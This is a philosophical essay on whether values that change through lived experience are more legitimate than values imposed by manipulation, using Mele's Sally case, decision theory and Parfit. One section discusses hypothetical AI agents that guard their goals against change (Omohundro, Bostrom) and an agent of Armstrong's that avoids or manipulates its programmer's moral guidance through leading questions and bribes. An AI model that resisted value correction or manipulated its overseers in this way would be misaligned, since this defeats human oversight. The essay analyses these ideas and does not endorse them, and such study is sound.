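# Values that drift through experience and values changed from outside: is one change more legitimate than the other?

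## Two ways to end up with different values

A person's values, the things she cares about and thinks good, change over her lifetime, mostly through ordinary living. Few people object to this, but many object when a brainwasher, a drug or a surgeon produces the same change. Philosophers have debated whether anything justifies this difference in reaction, in separate literatures on free will and moral responsibility, autonomy, personal identity, and rational choice, and they have not agreed. In this dispute, a change of values is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever one thinks of the values it produced.

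### Chuck, Sally and Natalie

A much-discussed pair of cases comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes his 2019 version. In one of them, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted about both the torture and his merciless bullying of vulnerable people. He succeeded, and today he stalked and killed a homeless man named Don.

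Sally went to bed last night as one of the kindest people on Earth. Her character left no room for even a desire to do anyone serious bodily harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists who had worked out Chuck's system of values erased the values of hers that competed with it and implanted his. They left her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, George, whom she had always found unpleasant, and the desire surprises her, because she remembers what she was like yesterday. She thinks it over and judges, correctly, that it fits everything else she now values. She sees no good reason to hold back so long as she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon. (In earlier versions of the case her name is Beth.)

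In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) holds that a person values something when she is motivated towards it and believes it to be good. The psychologists have given Sally both the motivation and the belief, so she has more than an alien urge. When she kills, her motives match Chuck's, and her ability to deliberate and respond to reasons may match his too. Many readers still judge that Chuck is morally responsible for his killing and that Sally is not responsible for hers.

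De Marco and Cyr then describe a similar case without the psychologists. Natalie was as sweet as Sally had been until a strange electromagnetic storm passed over her house in the night and changed her in much the same way. She wakes, deliberates and kills her neighbour. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to excuse Natalie too, which suggests that the psychologists' scheming is not what excuses Sally. Bypassing could explain both cases. It is a change in a person's attitudes that goes around her capacities to assess, endorse, revise or reject them. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known dissenter, denied that there was any contrast with Chuck to explain, because he thought only a person's present state of mind bears on her responsibility.

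Chuck is unusual, though. He decided to become what he is and worked at it, and Mele stipulates that he was responsible for doing so. Most people whose values have changed since they were twenty never decided to change them. The two stories therefore contrast imposed change with deliberate self-change, and neither covers the more common case of slow, unplanned change.

### Preferences, drift and transformation

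A preference is a comparison between options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*). A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning each outcome a number for how much she values it. A lasting change of values is then the replacement of one utility function by another. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines that he has a close group of friends and helps to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults. He could adopt a child, which would leave much less time for either. Suppose his utility function gives his present life a 10 and life as a parent a 6. He knows that if he adopted, he would come to love the child, and the two numbers might then swap places.

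A utility function contains no information about how someone came to have their values. Chuck's and Sally's utility functions could assign the same number to every outcome that bears on the killings, so whatever separates the two must lie outside those functions.

Pettigrew sorts changes of values by speed, duration and cause. Some are gradual and have no particular cause, like the political move from left to right with age that the playwright Alan Bennett called a "dreary safari". A diagnosis of serious illness, a bereavement, a friend's betrayal or a profound book can change a person's values abruptly and from outside. Other changes follow from the person's own choice. Becoming a parent tends to change values quickly, while joining the police changes them slowly. Someone who prizes self-direction may join knowing that recruits nearly always absorb the values of their workplace, and gradually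 become more conformist. Pettigrew adds temptation, where the change is abrupt and temporary. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, once he has logged on he wants thirty, and when he logs off his old preference returns.

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways of going through a decision that changes the person who makes it. A person who opts knows that she faces a real choice, that it will transform her beliefs and utilities, and that she cannot undo it. The option she rejected stays with her afterwards, and she may measure her life against it. A convert also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels as if she has no alternative, and she comes to see her former life as wrong or wicked. A drifter knows that she is making decisions but does not notice that any of them is big. She can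 see only in retrospect that together they settled the shape of her life.

Ullmann-Margalit's evidence of drifting comes from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people locked into marriages and careers that they had never definitely decided on. Janis and Mann also reported a study of lawbreakers, many of whom had reached a life of crime without choosing it at any stage. From literature, she contrasts Effi Briest, who drifts into her affair, with Anna Karenina, who opts for hers. She thinks there is sometimes a case for calling drifters self-deceived when an informed onlooker would see that their first step puts them on an irreversible course.

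More broadly, drift can also mean any lasting change in a person's values that builds up through many small experiences, with no single moment of decision. Carel and Kidd (2019) give an example in *Expanding transformative experience* that involves hardly any decision. A white person living in a non-white neighbourhood sees officials who dismiss residents, patchy public services, and police who are rough with the local youths. Each incident could seem like a mishap, but over time the resident comes to see them as evidence of racism, and his values move towards those of his neighbours.

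In an imposed change, the opposite case, something outside the person, whether another agent or a blind force, changes her values, and her own living and thinking do not. By that definition, the change in Pettigrew's patient was not imposed. Her diagnosis was sudden and came from outside, but her own response to the news changed what she cared about. The changes in Sally and Natalie were imposed. Ullmann-Margalit's scheme covers neither of them, because it expressly leaves out turning points that come from an external event, such as an accident or a stock market collapse.

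Much of the recent writing on value change uses another term, transformative experience, which the philosopher L. A. Paul introduced. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) defines it as an experience that both teaches a person what it is like, which she could not have known without having it, and changes a core personal preference. Her standard real-life example is having a child. Paul writes that one is strictly speaking the same person afterwards, but the self has changed.

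Transformation can be slow as well as sudden, so it overlaps with drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry points out that smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them afterwards, transforms nobody, but a relationship that lasts decades can leave a person with preferences she could not have imagined at the start. Carel and Kidd argue that mundane experiences can add up to a transformation, and that many transformations are not chosen. Someone who instinctively runs into the road to save a child and loses the use of her legs has been through an unchosen transformation, as had Primo Levi when he came out of Auschwitz.

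Sally's operation does not fit Paul's definition well. In Paul's account, the new knowledge typically leads to the new preferences. Sally slept through the operation and learned nothing from it. Her preferences changed first, and she found out in the morning.

### Five differences at once

Comparing ordinary drift with Sally's case is a poor test of which change is more legitimate, because the two cases differ in at least five ways.

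| | Typical drift | Sally | Natalie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years | One night | One night |
| Route | Experience, and her own thinking about it | Direct action on the brain | Direct action on the brain |
| Another agent behind the change | Nobody in charge of it | The psychologists | None |
| The person's approval | Usually, if she considers it at all | Not before; yes afterwards | Not before; yes afterwards |
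| The new values | Mixed, rarely monstrous | Murderous | Murderous |

Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain the intuition. Natalie's case is useful because it removes one of them, the involvement of another agent, but it leaves the other four in place. Someone who excuses her might be reacting to the way the storm affected her mind, to the speed of the change, or simply to the horror of what she now wants.

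A grave diagnosis can change people's priorities abruptly, and hardly anyone thinks the new priorities are suspect for that reason, so speed alone is unlikely to explain why some changes seem less legitimate than others. Speed might still matter indirectly, since a slow change leaves time to notice and object.

In one of Mele's cases, the manipulators give Chuck values like Sally's original ones, and he spends the next day on charitable deeds that would have been unthinkable to him before. In their survey *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) expect many people to give him no credit, just as they give Sally no blame. Some philosophers, however, think he deserves praise. If these philosophers still excuse Sally, their verdict on her must depend partly on her new values being bad.

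Whether someone approves of a change in her values depends on when one asks. Yesterday, Sally would have been appalled by the desire that she has today examined and found in order. The same thing can happen without a brain operation. In *Big Decisions*, a later version of her essay, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to turn into the "boring type" that his friends had become as parents. He had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy with it. A deep enough change of values tends to make the person approve of the change, so Sally's contentment in the morning is weak evidence that hers was acceptable. But the father's contentment comes from the same sort of source, and most people are inclined to take his seriously.

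### What "legitimate" runs together

The word "illegitimate" is also ambiguous. Someone who calls Sally's change illegitimate may mean that somebody wronged her, that the values she woke up with are not her own, that she is not responsible for killing George, or that she ought not to act on her new values. They may also mean that others would have been entitled to stop the operation and are now entitled to reverse it.

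These are five different questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Nobody wronged Natalie, since storms have no duties, but that leaves open whether her new values are hers. Levi's captors wronged him about as gravely as people can wrong anyone. Yet he wrote that the past, taken as a whole, had made him "richer and surer", and it would be strange to tell him that the outlook he brought home belonged to someone else. Chuck should not act on his values, even though they are as much his own as anybody's. The reformed Chuck should continue his charity, though he may deserve no credit for it.

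Undoing a change in values raises its own difficulty, because restoring Sally would take a second operation of the same kind as the first, and by the afternoon she would refuse consent. Pettigrew describes a milder case in which a government uses subliminal messages, emotional blackmail and other covert methods to push a man into adopting a child, though he is firmly opposed to it. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he says he is glad. The methods still seem incompatible with his autonomy, but it would be peculiar to think that making him stop loving his child would serve his interests.

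Most of the literature on manipulation addresses only one of the five questions, whether the person is responsible for what she does. The cases owe much of their prominence to an argument about free will, which De Marco and Cyr summarize in their survey. The first premise is that the manipulated person is not responsible for her act. The second is that nothing relevant separates her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. The conclusion is that ordinary people in such a world are not responsible either. Philosophers introduced Sally's case and similar ones to support the first premise and to test replies to the second, not to show when a change of values is acceptable.

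We therefore need an argument to extend a verdict about responsibility to the other questions. Even that verdict is less secure than the stories make it seem. Björnsson, in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, accepts that a sudden reversal of values may lessen a person's blame, but holds that we should explain away the intuition that it removes blame entirely. John Martin Fischer thinks that readers of such cases are really noticing a loss of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. Michael McKenna has held that a victim like Sally is just as responsible for her deed as her unmanipulated counterpart, although the counterpart is also responsible for the character he acts from. All three can agree that something has gone wrong in Sally's case and still disagree about which of the five questions it bears on.

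Mele's condition concerns only direct responsibility, the kind that doesn't derive wholly from responsibility for something else the person did. It applies when very recent manipulation, without the person's consent, has suddenly and radically reversed values she was responsible for having. It doesn't cover Sally ten years later, if she has lived with Chuck's values all that time, or settle whether a surgeon may put the old ones back. A person's values may also be her own even if she isn't responsible for them. Mele notes that small children do things on purpose before they can be morally responsible. A four-year-old's love of her dog is her own, even though she is too young to be held responsible for it.

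## What decision theory says: by present values, either change is a loss

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, gives no reason to treat drift and imposed change differently. An agent with utility function u ranks her options by expected utility, the average of the scores u gives to the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. She evaluates a switch to a different function, v, as she would any other event, by its consequences. She works out what she would choose once she had v and calculates the expected utility of those choices under u, whatever caused the switch.

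Suppose a person's utility function changes from u to v. Outcomes A, B and C score 10, 6 and 0 on u, and 0, 6 and 10 on v. With u she chooses A, but with v she will choose C, so she loses 10 points, as measured by u, every time the choice comes up. Once she has v, the loss is the same whether a surgeon replaced u overnight or a hundred small experiences each moved her a hundredth of the way.

She does lose less in the meantime if her values change slowly. If she chooses once a day and each day moves her one step, she picks A for the first 40 days, B for the next 20 and C from then on (settling ties in favour of her old choice). Measured by u, she loses 480 points over the hundred days, compared with 1,000 if the surgeon had operated the night before. But a pill that changed her values by one per cent a day would reduce her loss by the same amount, because the reduction comes from the delay,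 whatever causes the change.

Someone who already has v can do the same calculation and get the opposite answer, because by her values keeping u would have been a loss of 10. The theory contains no third function for deciding between u and v.

Economic models of changing tastes can also treat all causes alike. Dietrich (2008), in *Modelling change in individual characteristics*, counts anything that affects the person as an experience, including a child's smile, an earthquake, a drug and the onset of Alzheimer's disease. In his linear model, a person has a state s, such as how much she likes wine, and a strength x, which measures how hard she is to move. An experience pulls her towards another state s′ with strength y. Her new state is the weighted average (xs + ys′)/(x + y), and her strength rises to x + y. Suppose she starts at 0 with a strength of 10. One experience that pulls her towards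 10 with a strength of 10 would take her to 5. A hundred experiences that each pull her towards 10 with a strength of 0.1 would also take her to 5.

The result changes if u also depends on how an outcome comes about. Suppose she adds 4 points to any outcome she reaches through her own living and thinking. Keeping u and choosing A is then worth 14, drifting into choosing C is worth 4, and choosing C after surgery is worth 0. She now has more reason to avoid surgery than drift. But this difference depends entirely on her tastes. Someone else might give the 4 points to surgery because it is quick, without violating any axiom of the theory.

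An agent may also accept a change of values if accepting serves its present values better than refusing. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an imaginary machine whose only goal is to produce paper clips and which is considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It should choose the course that would lead to more paper clips, which will normally be to keep its current goal. But if a more powerful machine captures it and orders it to switch, obeying may lead to more paper clips than refusing. Similarly, someone may take a job that she expects to coarsen her because she now values the pay.

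### Guarding one's goals

This reasoning became prominent as a prediction about artificial intelligence. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives unless someone explicitly counteracted them. In a conference talk based on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said one of these was a drive to preserve the utility function, because an agent that starts maximizing something else will do badly by its present standard. He imagined a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, and his argument treated a mutation and a malicious arsonist's suggestion as equivalent causes.

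Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the function stored inside the agent is set to zero. Storing the function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might make itself want revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and let its rivals see this to deter them. He thought the first two were unlikely to matter much.

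The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea further. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still lists preserving final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, among the aims that writers commonly attribute to almost any rational agent.

If the argument applied to people without qualification, a rational person would be wary of serious novels and close friends, since either might change what she cares about. Most people aren't wary of them, perhaps partly because they don't know exactly what their values are. They also have less at stake than a machine that controlled much of the future, which could lose almost everything it wanted if its goals changed. One person's change of values makes little difference to the world, especially if many other people still hold her old ones.

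Some critics go further and hold that nobody has a good reason to resist drift. On their view, people value altruism, for example, because the conditions of their lives led them to, and if those conditions change and the altruism fades, there is nothing wrong with that. Wanting to keep one's present values is only attachment to what one has and fear of losing it. But every value has causes that might have been different, so the argument would leave people with no reason to keep any of their values, including their aversion to murder. Sally could have used it to justify letting the psychologists in. The argument also assumes that a value isn't worth protecting if circumstances produced it, which is itself a value judgement that a committed altruist can reject.

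Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, make a narrower objection. Instrumental rationality requires people to take the means to their ends. Someone who has given up an end no longer has it, so she doesn't violate this requirement by doing nothing to achieve it. In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever it is put in front of her. She drops the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down cake from a friend. They argue that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

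A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to a blue wall, so if she decides not to press the button, she is irrational at that moment, while she still wants the wall blue. This seems right if Marian wants the wall to end up blue whatever she wants by then. It is less clear for Ronya, who might want to have cake only as long as she still wants it.

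The dispute is about which values to use in scoring the future. If the agent with u scores every future day on u, she loses 10 a day by switching to v. If she scores each day by the values she will have on that day, she loses nothing, because C is worth 10 to her once she has v. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper pointed out a problem with this second method, which is that the agent would want to change at once to whatever goals were easiest to satisfy. By that method, if a drug could make her assign 1,000 to looking at a doorknob, she should take it. Under either method, it makes no difference whether the new values came from a drug or from years of experience.

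### Counting some changes as learning

The main way to restore a difference between the two kinds of change is to deny that some changes of preference are changes of values. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a new moral argument may have found out what she cared about all along, whereas she learns nothing if a cosmic ray strikes her brain and alters what she wants. On this approach, her everyday preferences follow from a deeper, fixed utility function together with what she knows, and experience changes those preferences by changing what she knows.

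In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) took this idea to its limit. They proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. For example, the more good music a person hears, the more of it she tends to want, which looks like a change of taste. In their account, she wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her own time and skill. Listening builds up the skill, so the same amount of appreciation takes her less time to produce. They count this as a fall in its price, so she consumes more of it even though her utility function has not changed.

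They treated heroin in the same way, except that each dose reduces the user's capacity to produce euphoria later. If she still wants almost as much euphoria when it takes more heroin to produce, she will take more and more heroin and get less and less euphoria from it, again without any change of taste.

Stigler and Becker defended stable tastes as a productive assumption but conceded that it can't be proved directly. They worried that economists who attribute a change in behaviour to tastes stop looking for an explanation. Assuming stable tastes is reasonable for economists, but the assumption is too flexible to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and vintage steam trains at ninety. She may have wanted physical pleasure all along, and only her body has changed. By the same reasoning, Sally always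 wanted satisfaction, and the psychologists only changed what gives it to her.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, describes three models. In the first, new information explains every change of preference, while the person's fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. The second also lets her prior beliefs change, and the third lets her fundamental desires change as well. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, think that fundamental desires do change. Someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant need not have learned anything about fires or tax. Bradley also has a Bayesian model of how a person adjusts the rest of her preferences when some of them change. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticizes it as unrealistic and as leaving out an important mechanism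 of change.

If experience only reveals what a fixed utility function already implied, a person's present valuation of something should equal the average of the valuations she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she has never listened properly to jazz. She thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it is worth 10 to her and a 0.7 chance that it is worth 1, so she values it at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. After a year of listening she will rate it at either 10 or 1, but the weighted average of those ratings is 3.7, the same as her present valuation.

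Suppose she also rates a cult's hymns at 3.7, and the cult guarantees that she will rate them at 8 after a month on its farm. If she believes the month would show her what the hymns are really worth, she should already rate them at 8. If she doesn't believe this, she expects the month to change her without teaching her anything.

The rule carries over from probability theory. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will make her 90 per cent sure of something should be 90 per cent sure of it today. If she is about to learn whether o is true, her present probability for a hypothesis h must satisfy P(h) = P(h|o)P(o) + P(h|not-o)P(not-o), so she cannot expect the evidence to raise or lower that probability on average. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applies this to an agent that is uncertain which values are correct, and calls the result "conservation of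 expected ethics".

A change can pass this test without being learning. A drug that scrambles people's tastes at random might set her rating of jazz to 10 with a probability of 0.3 and to 1 with a probability of 0.7, regardless of what jazz is actually worth to her. The average is 3.7, as before. Even if jazz is worth 10 to her, the drug will leave her rating at 1 seven times out of ten. She has learned something only if her later rating depends on what jazz is actually worth to her, and we can't tell from the average whether it does.

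Failing the test doesn't prove that a change is illegitimate, either. A ten-year-old who finds romance disgusting may know from watching her older sisters that she will feel differently at sixteen. Her present valuation and her prediction are as far apart as they were in the cult case, yet hardly anyone thinks puberty is illegitimate.

Parenthood is a harder case for the test. Pettigrew's would-be adopter gives life as a parent a 6 and knows that he would later give it a 10, so by the numbers he is in the same position as the recruit to the cult. A defender of the learning view could tell him to raise the 6 to a 10 now, since he already knows what he would learn. That advice is sound only if becoming a parent is a reliable way to learn what is valuable and joining the cult is not. This may well be true, but the rule about averages cannot establish it. The same difficulty arises with aspiration,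 in which someone works towards a value she does not yet fully grasp.

Pettigrew also doubts that a single constant preference underlies the changing ones. In the rollercoaster case, it can be a preference for pleasure, but it is hard to say what constant preference would make him avoid adoption beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. And if Paul is right that nobody can know what a transformative experience is like without having it, Pettigrew may have no well-founded probabilities to average.

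### Steering one's own education

Even real learning can go wrong if the learner has some control over what it is taught. Armstrong imagines an artificial agent that thinks it is equally likely that it should bake cakes or that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and each cake or death is worth one point if that is what it should produce. It can also ask its programmer first.

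Suppose the agent scores its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. A cake is then worth half a point and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it will do one or the other with equal probability, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The same calculation made the switch from u to v look like a loss. The remedy is to score each case by the values that the answer would show to be correct. Asking is then worth the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, so the agent asks.

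Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its values will not change until it hears the answer. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1 point, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have schemed to get that answer. Armstrong lists some ways it could do so, including choosing whom to ask, catching people when they are tired, asking leading questions, and offering bribes. People do much the same, as when a man who wants to leave his wife consults the friends he expects to agree.

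Conservation of expected ethics rules out this kind of steering, because it forbids any action that shifts the agent's expected confidence in a value. Armstrong shows that this rule is too weak. Suppose an agent is split 50–50 on whether it should make cakes or kill. It can do three of whichever is easier or one of whichever is harder, and it will learn which is which before it acts. A reliable source is about to announce that the harder option is the right one. The announcement would leave the agent's confidence at 50–50, so the rule is satisfied. But the agent would then do the harder thing and score 1, instead of doing the easier thing for an expected score of 1.5, so it would prefer not to hear the announcement. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, including facts about which option is easier. An agent that met this condition would want to learn about values only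 in order to make better decisions. He admits that it isn't clear how to build one.

Much ordinary drift would fail this stricter condition. People choose or avoid friends, newspapers and neighbourhoods partly because of the values they expect to absorb from them. Natalie, by contrast, had no influence over the storm. Whether a person steered a change therefore doesn't settle whether it was legitimate, although steering is a reason to be suspicious of what she says she has learned.

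Armstrong also offers a cruder design, which makes the agent indifferent to having its values changed. When the agent switches from u to v, a correction subtracts what it expects to get by v's standard and adds what it would have expected to get by u's standard had it kept u. In the example with A, B and C, both figures are 10. The agent expects a total of 10 whether it switches or not, so it has no reason to resist the switch or to bring it about. Until the switch, it pursues only u, and would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain in u. Armstrong wants the agent to resist illegitimate changes, so the correction applies only to changes that the designers have programmed it to accept. The designers must therefore first decide which changes are legitimate.

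### Choosing for a self with other values

People have no such correction built in, and they still have to decide whether to have children. Paul argues that for these decisions, the usual advice to choose the option one most prefers doesn't specify whether to use one's present preferences or the ones the choice would produce.

The would-be adopter could make the plan that is best by his present preferences and stick to it, as some decision theorists recommend in cases of temptation. Pettigrew objects that anyone who could plan her whole life this way would be bound for good by the preferences she had when she made the plan, and that this seems to make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. Or the adopter could ask himself which set of preferences he would prefer to have. But he now prefers the ones he has while childless, and would probably prefer a parent's once he became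 a parent.

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group of successive selves. The self who is deciding should use a weighted average of all the selves' utility functions, past, present and future. In evaluating an option, it should include only the future selves who would exist if it chose that option.

For example, we can ignore past selves and give the adopter's present self a weight of w and his later self a weight of 1 − w. If he stays childless, both selves score that life at 10, so the average is 10. If he adopts, his present self scores the result at 6 and his later self at 10, so the average is below 10 as long as his present self has any weight. On these numbers he should not adopt, even though he would be glad if he did. But if his later self would score parenthood at 14, the average is 6w + 14(1 − w), which is more than 10 whenever w is less than 1/2.

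The result then depends on the weights. Pettigrew leaves open whether the deciding self should get more weight than the others, whether every self must get some, and whether past selves should get any. The averages also make sense only if a point means the same to each self, which is hard to establish when their values differ.

Giving weight to a later self's scores raises a further question when somebody else has created that self. Suppose that on the evening before the operation, the psychologists invite Sally to come in voluntarily. She scores her present life at 10 and life as a killer at 0, but they can make her later self score that life at 100. If the later self has a weight of only 0.2, the operation scores 20 against 10 for her present life, so by this calculation she should agree to it. A manipulator could get the same result in any such case by making the later self's score high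 enough, as long as that self has some weight and scores have no upper limit.

Giving imposed selves no weight would solve this, but it assumes that imposed changes are illegitimate, so the weighted average could no longer explain why they are. It would also have strange implications after the change. The man whose government tricked him into adopting now loves his child. If his new self gets no weight, he should decide how to treat the child by the values he held when he was firmly against having one. Few people would accept that, though many would be relieved if Sally, when she thinks about George, went by the values she had yesterday.

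The weights could instead depend on how closely each self is connected to the one making the decision, through memory, intention, belief and desire. A self that came about gradually would not automatically get more weight under this rule. At twenty, someone might be more closely connected to the person she would be after an operation tomorrow than to the person she will have drifted into being by seventy.

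## The view that drift keeps the person and imposed change replaces her

If drift left a person intact and an operation like Sally's put somebody else in her place, we could easily justify reacting differently to the two changes. People sometimes talk as if this happens. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. He survived, but according to an account that may be partly myth, he changed from a quiet and responsible man into one so coarse that his employers would not take him back, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Shoemaker and Tobia, in *Personal Identity*, point out that this phrase is strange, since the friends were talking about Gage. Psychologists have since run experiments on when people say such things, but these don't settle whether the people are right.

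The argument from personal identity has three premises. The first is that a person's values have authority for her, meaning that they are hers to live by, only if she is the one who came to hold them. The second is that drift preserves the relation that makes her the same person over time, and the third is that sudden imposition breaks it. If all three are true, imposed values lack the authority for her that drifted values can have.

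If the argument worked, the storm would have replaced Natalie as thoroughly as the psychologists replaced Sally, and it wouldn't matter that nobody was behind the storm. The argument would also explain why we take seriously the contentment of the man who became a boring father but give so little weight to Sally's approval the next morning, because he approves of a change in his own life, while she would be a stranger approving of what happened to someone else.

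But "the same person" has two senses. Parfit (1984) illustrates them in *Reasons and Persons* with a white billiard ball that he paints red. It is still the same ball (numerical identity), but it is no longer exactly as it was (qualitative identity). Similarly, someone who expects marriage to make him a different person expects to survive the change in his character. The argument depends on the numerical sense. If Sally survived and only her character changed, then she did come to hold the new values, even though she did nothing to acquire them.

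### Links and chains

Parfit's account of the relation builds on John Locke's view that a person's identity depends on her consciousness of her past. If that consciousness means memory, a man who can't remember putting on his shirt this morning is not the man who put it on. Parfit therefore counted other direct links besides memory, such as the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, desire or character trait.

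Psychological connectedness consists of these direct links and comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong if a person keeps, over any one day, at least half as many links as nearly everyone does in real life. If nearly everyone keeps 1,000 links from one day to the next, for example, the threshold is 500. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Identity requires a chain of strong connections because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. A woman may be strongly connected each day to herself the day before, yet at sixty not be strongly connected to herself at thirty. By Parfit's psychological criterion, she is the same person as the thirty-year-old if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and the chain has not branched, as it would if a machine made two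 copies of her.

Drift easily meets this standard, since no single day removes much. But the direct links still wear away over time. Suppose a person loses three per cent of her remaining links to her present self each year. After 23 years she has less than half of them. Parfit thought that connectedness, which consists of these direct links, was more important than continuity, both in theory and in practice. If he was right, drift preserves a person's identity while slowly destroying the connectedness that matters more.

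Matheson (2013), in *Compatibilism and personal identity*, takes this to an extreme. Clive lives on a hidden island where people commonly reach the age of 1,000, continually developing new characters and forgetting their old ones. At 1,000 he has no memory of what he did at 20 and shares no traits with the young man he was, although an unbroken chain connects them. Matheson finds it preposterous to hold the old man responsible for what the young one did. A defender of the argument can reply that authority requires only short steps, because at 1,000 Clive is still strongly connected to the man who last revised his values. (Approval given one step at a time has the same structure.)

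### Does the cause have to be normal?

The argument is most promising where Parfit's criterion requires the right kind of cause. He distinguished three versions of this requirement. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, the Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest version allows any cause.

On the Narrow version, a person's character can change radically and still be continuous if the change has a normal cause. Parfit listed changes people bring about deliberately, changes that come naturally with growing older, and natural responses to certain kinds of experience. Continuity of character would fail if "abnormal interference, such as direct tampering with the brain" produced radical and unwanted changes. This is very nearly the distinction between drift and imposed change, so we need to ask whether the Narrow version explains it or only restates it.

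There is a good reason to insist that a memory have its normal cause. Parfit imagines a climber who loses consciousness in an accident and later learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from the later conversation, and a memory is supposed to come from the experience itself.

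A new character trait isn't a record of anything, so this reason doesn't apply to it. We would need another reason why growing older can transform a person's character without breaking its continuity but tampering can't, and the list of normal causes doesn't provide one.

The word "normal" doesn't support the distinction either. If it means "usual", operations that change people's values would start to preserve identity once enough people had them. If it means "proper", it is another word for "legitimate", and the argument is circular. Parfit's example also specifies that the changes are unwanted, so part of its appeal may come from the victim's lack of consent, which is a reason to object to the operation whether or not she survives it.

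Parfit argued that we don't need to choose between the three versions. He compared an abnormal cause of continuity to an artificial eye that gives a blind person visual experiences just like those he used to have. This would be just as good as seeing, even if we refused to call it that. Likewise, Parfit held that continuity without its normal cause would be as good as identity, even if it didn't amount to identity. His main example is a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars.

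This suggests that an abnormal cause is not in itself a loss. It still doesn't excuse the psychologists, because the replica keeps the traveller's values, while Sally lost hers. If Parfit is right, what matters is how much of Sally the operation removed.

### How much of Sally is left

Mele answered the worry about identity in a note to his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, which Matheson quotes. On the whole, Sally just before the operation is much more similar to Sally just after it than to herself as a toddler or newborn. Since she is in a familiar sense the same person as the toddler, Mele asks what prevents her from being the same person as the woman who wakes up. He adds that Sally before the operation and Sally after it may be strongly connected by Parfit's standard.

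The comparison with the toddler doesn't prove much by itself. A chain joins the adult to the toddler, and a defender of the argument can say that the operation cut the chain. Mele's reply therefore depends on whether Sally is strongly connected to herself across that night. She keeps her memories, her skills, her language, most of her beliefs and her dislike of George. If these make up 80 per cent of her links, she is well above the threshold and has lost about as much as she would in seven or eight years of drift at three per cent a year.

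A natural objection is that the links shouldn't all count equally, since losing one's kindness seems worse than forgetting any number of breakfasts. Lay's *Why Parfit's Psychological Criterion Does Not Work as a Personal Identity Theory* makes a similar criticism of the Narrow version and proposes that a person persists only if there is also moral continuity.

Giving values more weight changes the result. Suppose 200 of Sally's 1,000 links belong to her values, and each counts ten times as much as each of the other 800. Her total is then 800 + 2,000 = 2,800. The operation leaves her with 800, or 29 per cent, which is below half, so it breaks the chain.

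But this calculation separates fast changes from slow ones, and the defender needs to separate imposed change from drift. A pill that replaced one per cent of Sally's original values each day would remove only 20 of the 2,800 points a day. It would never break the chain, though after a hundred days she would have all of Chuck's values. By the same calculation, someone whose own thinking led her to overturn most of her values in an afternoon would cease to exist. To conclude that the pill replaces Sally, the defender would have to go back to requiring that the changes have a normal cause.

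There may also be no fact about whether Sally is the same person after the operation. Parfit describes a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members form a club with the same name and rules. If no rule or law settles whether it is the same club, the question is empty, because anyone who knows what the members did already knows everything there is to know. If the question about Sally is empty too, then anyone who knows which links the operation cut and how it cut them learns nothing more by asking whether she is still Sally, and any objection to the operation would have to rest on those facts.

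### Feeling the pull of an earlier outlook

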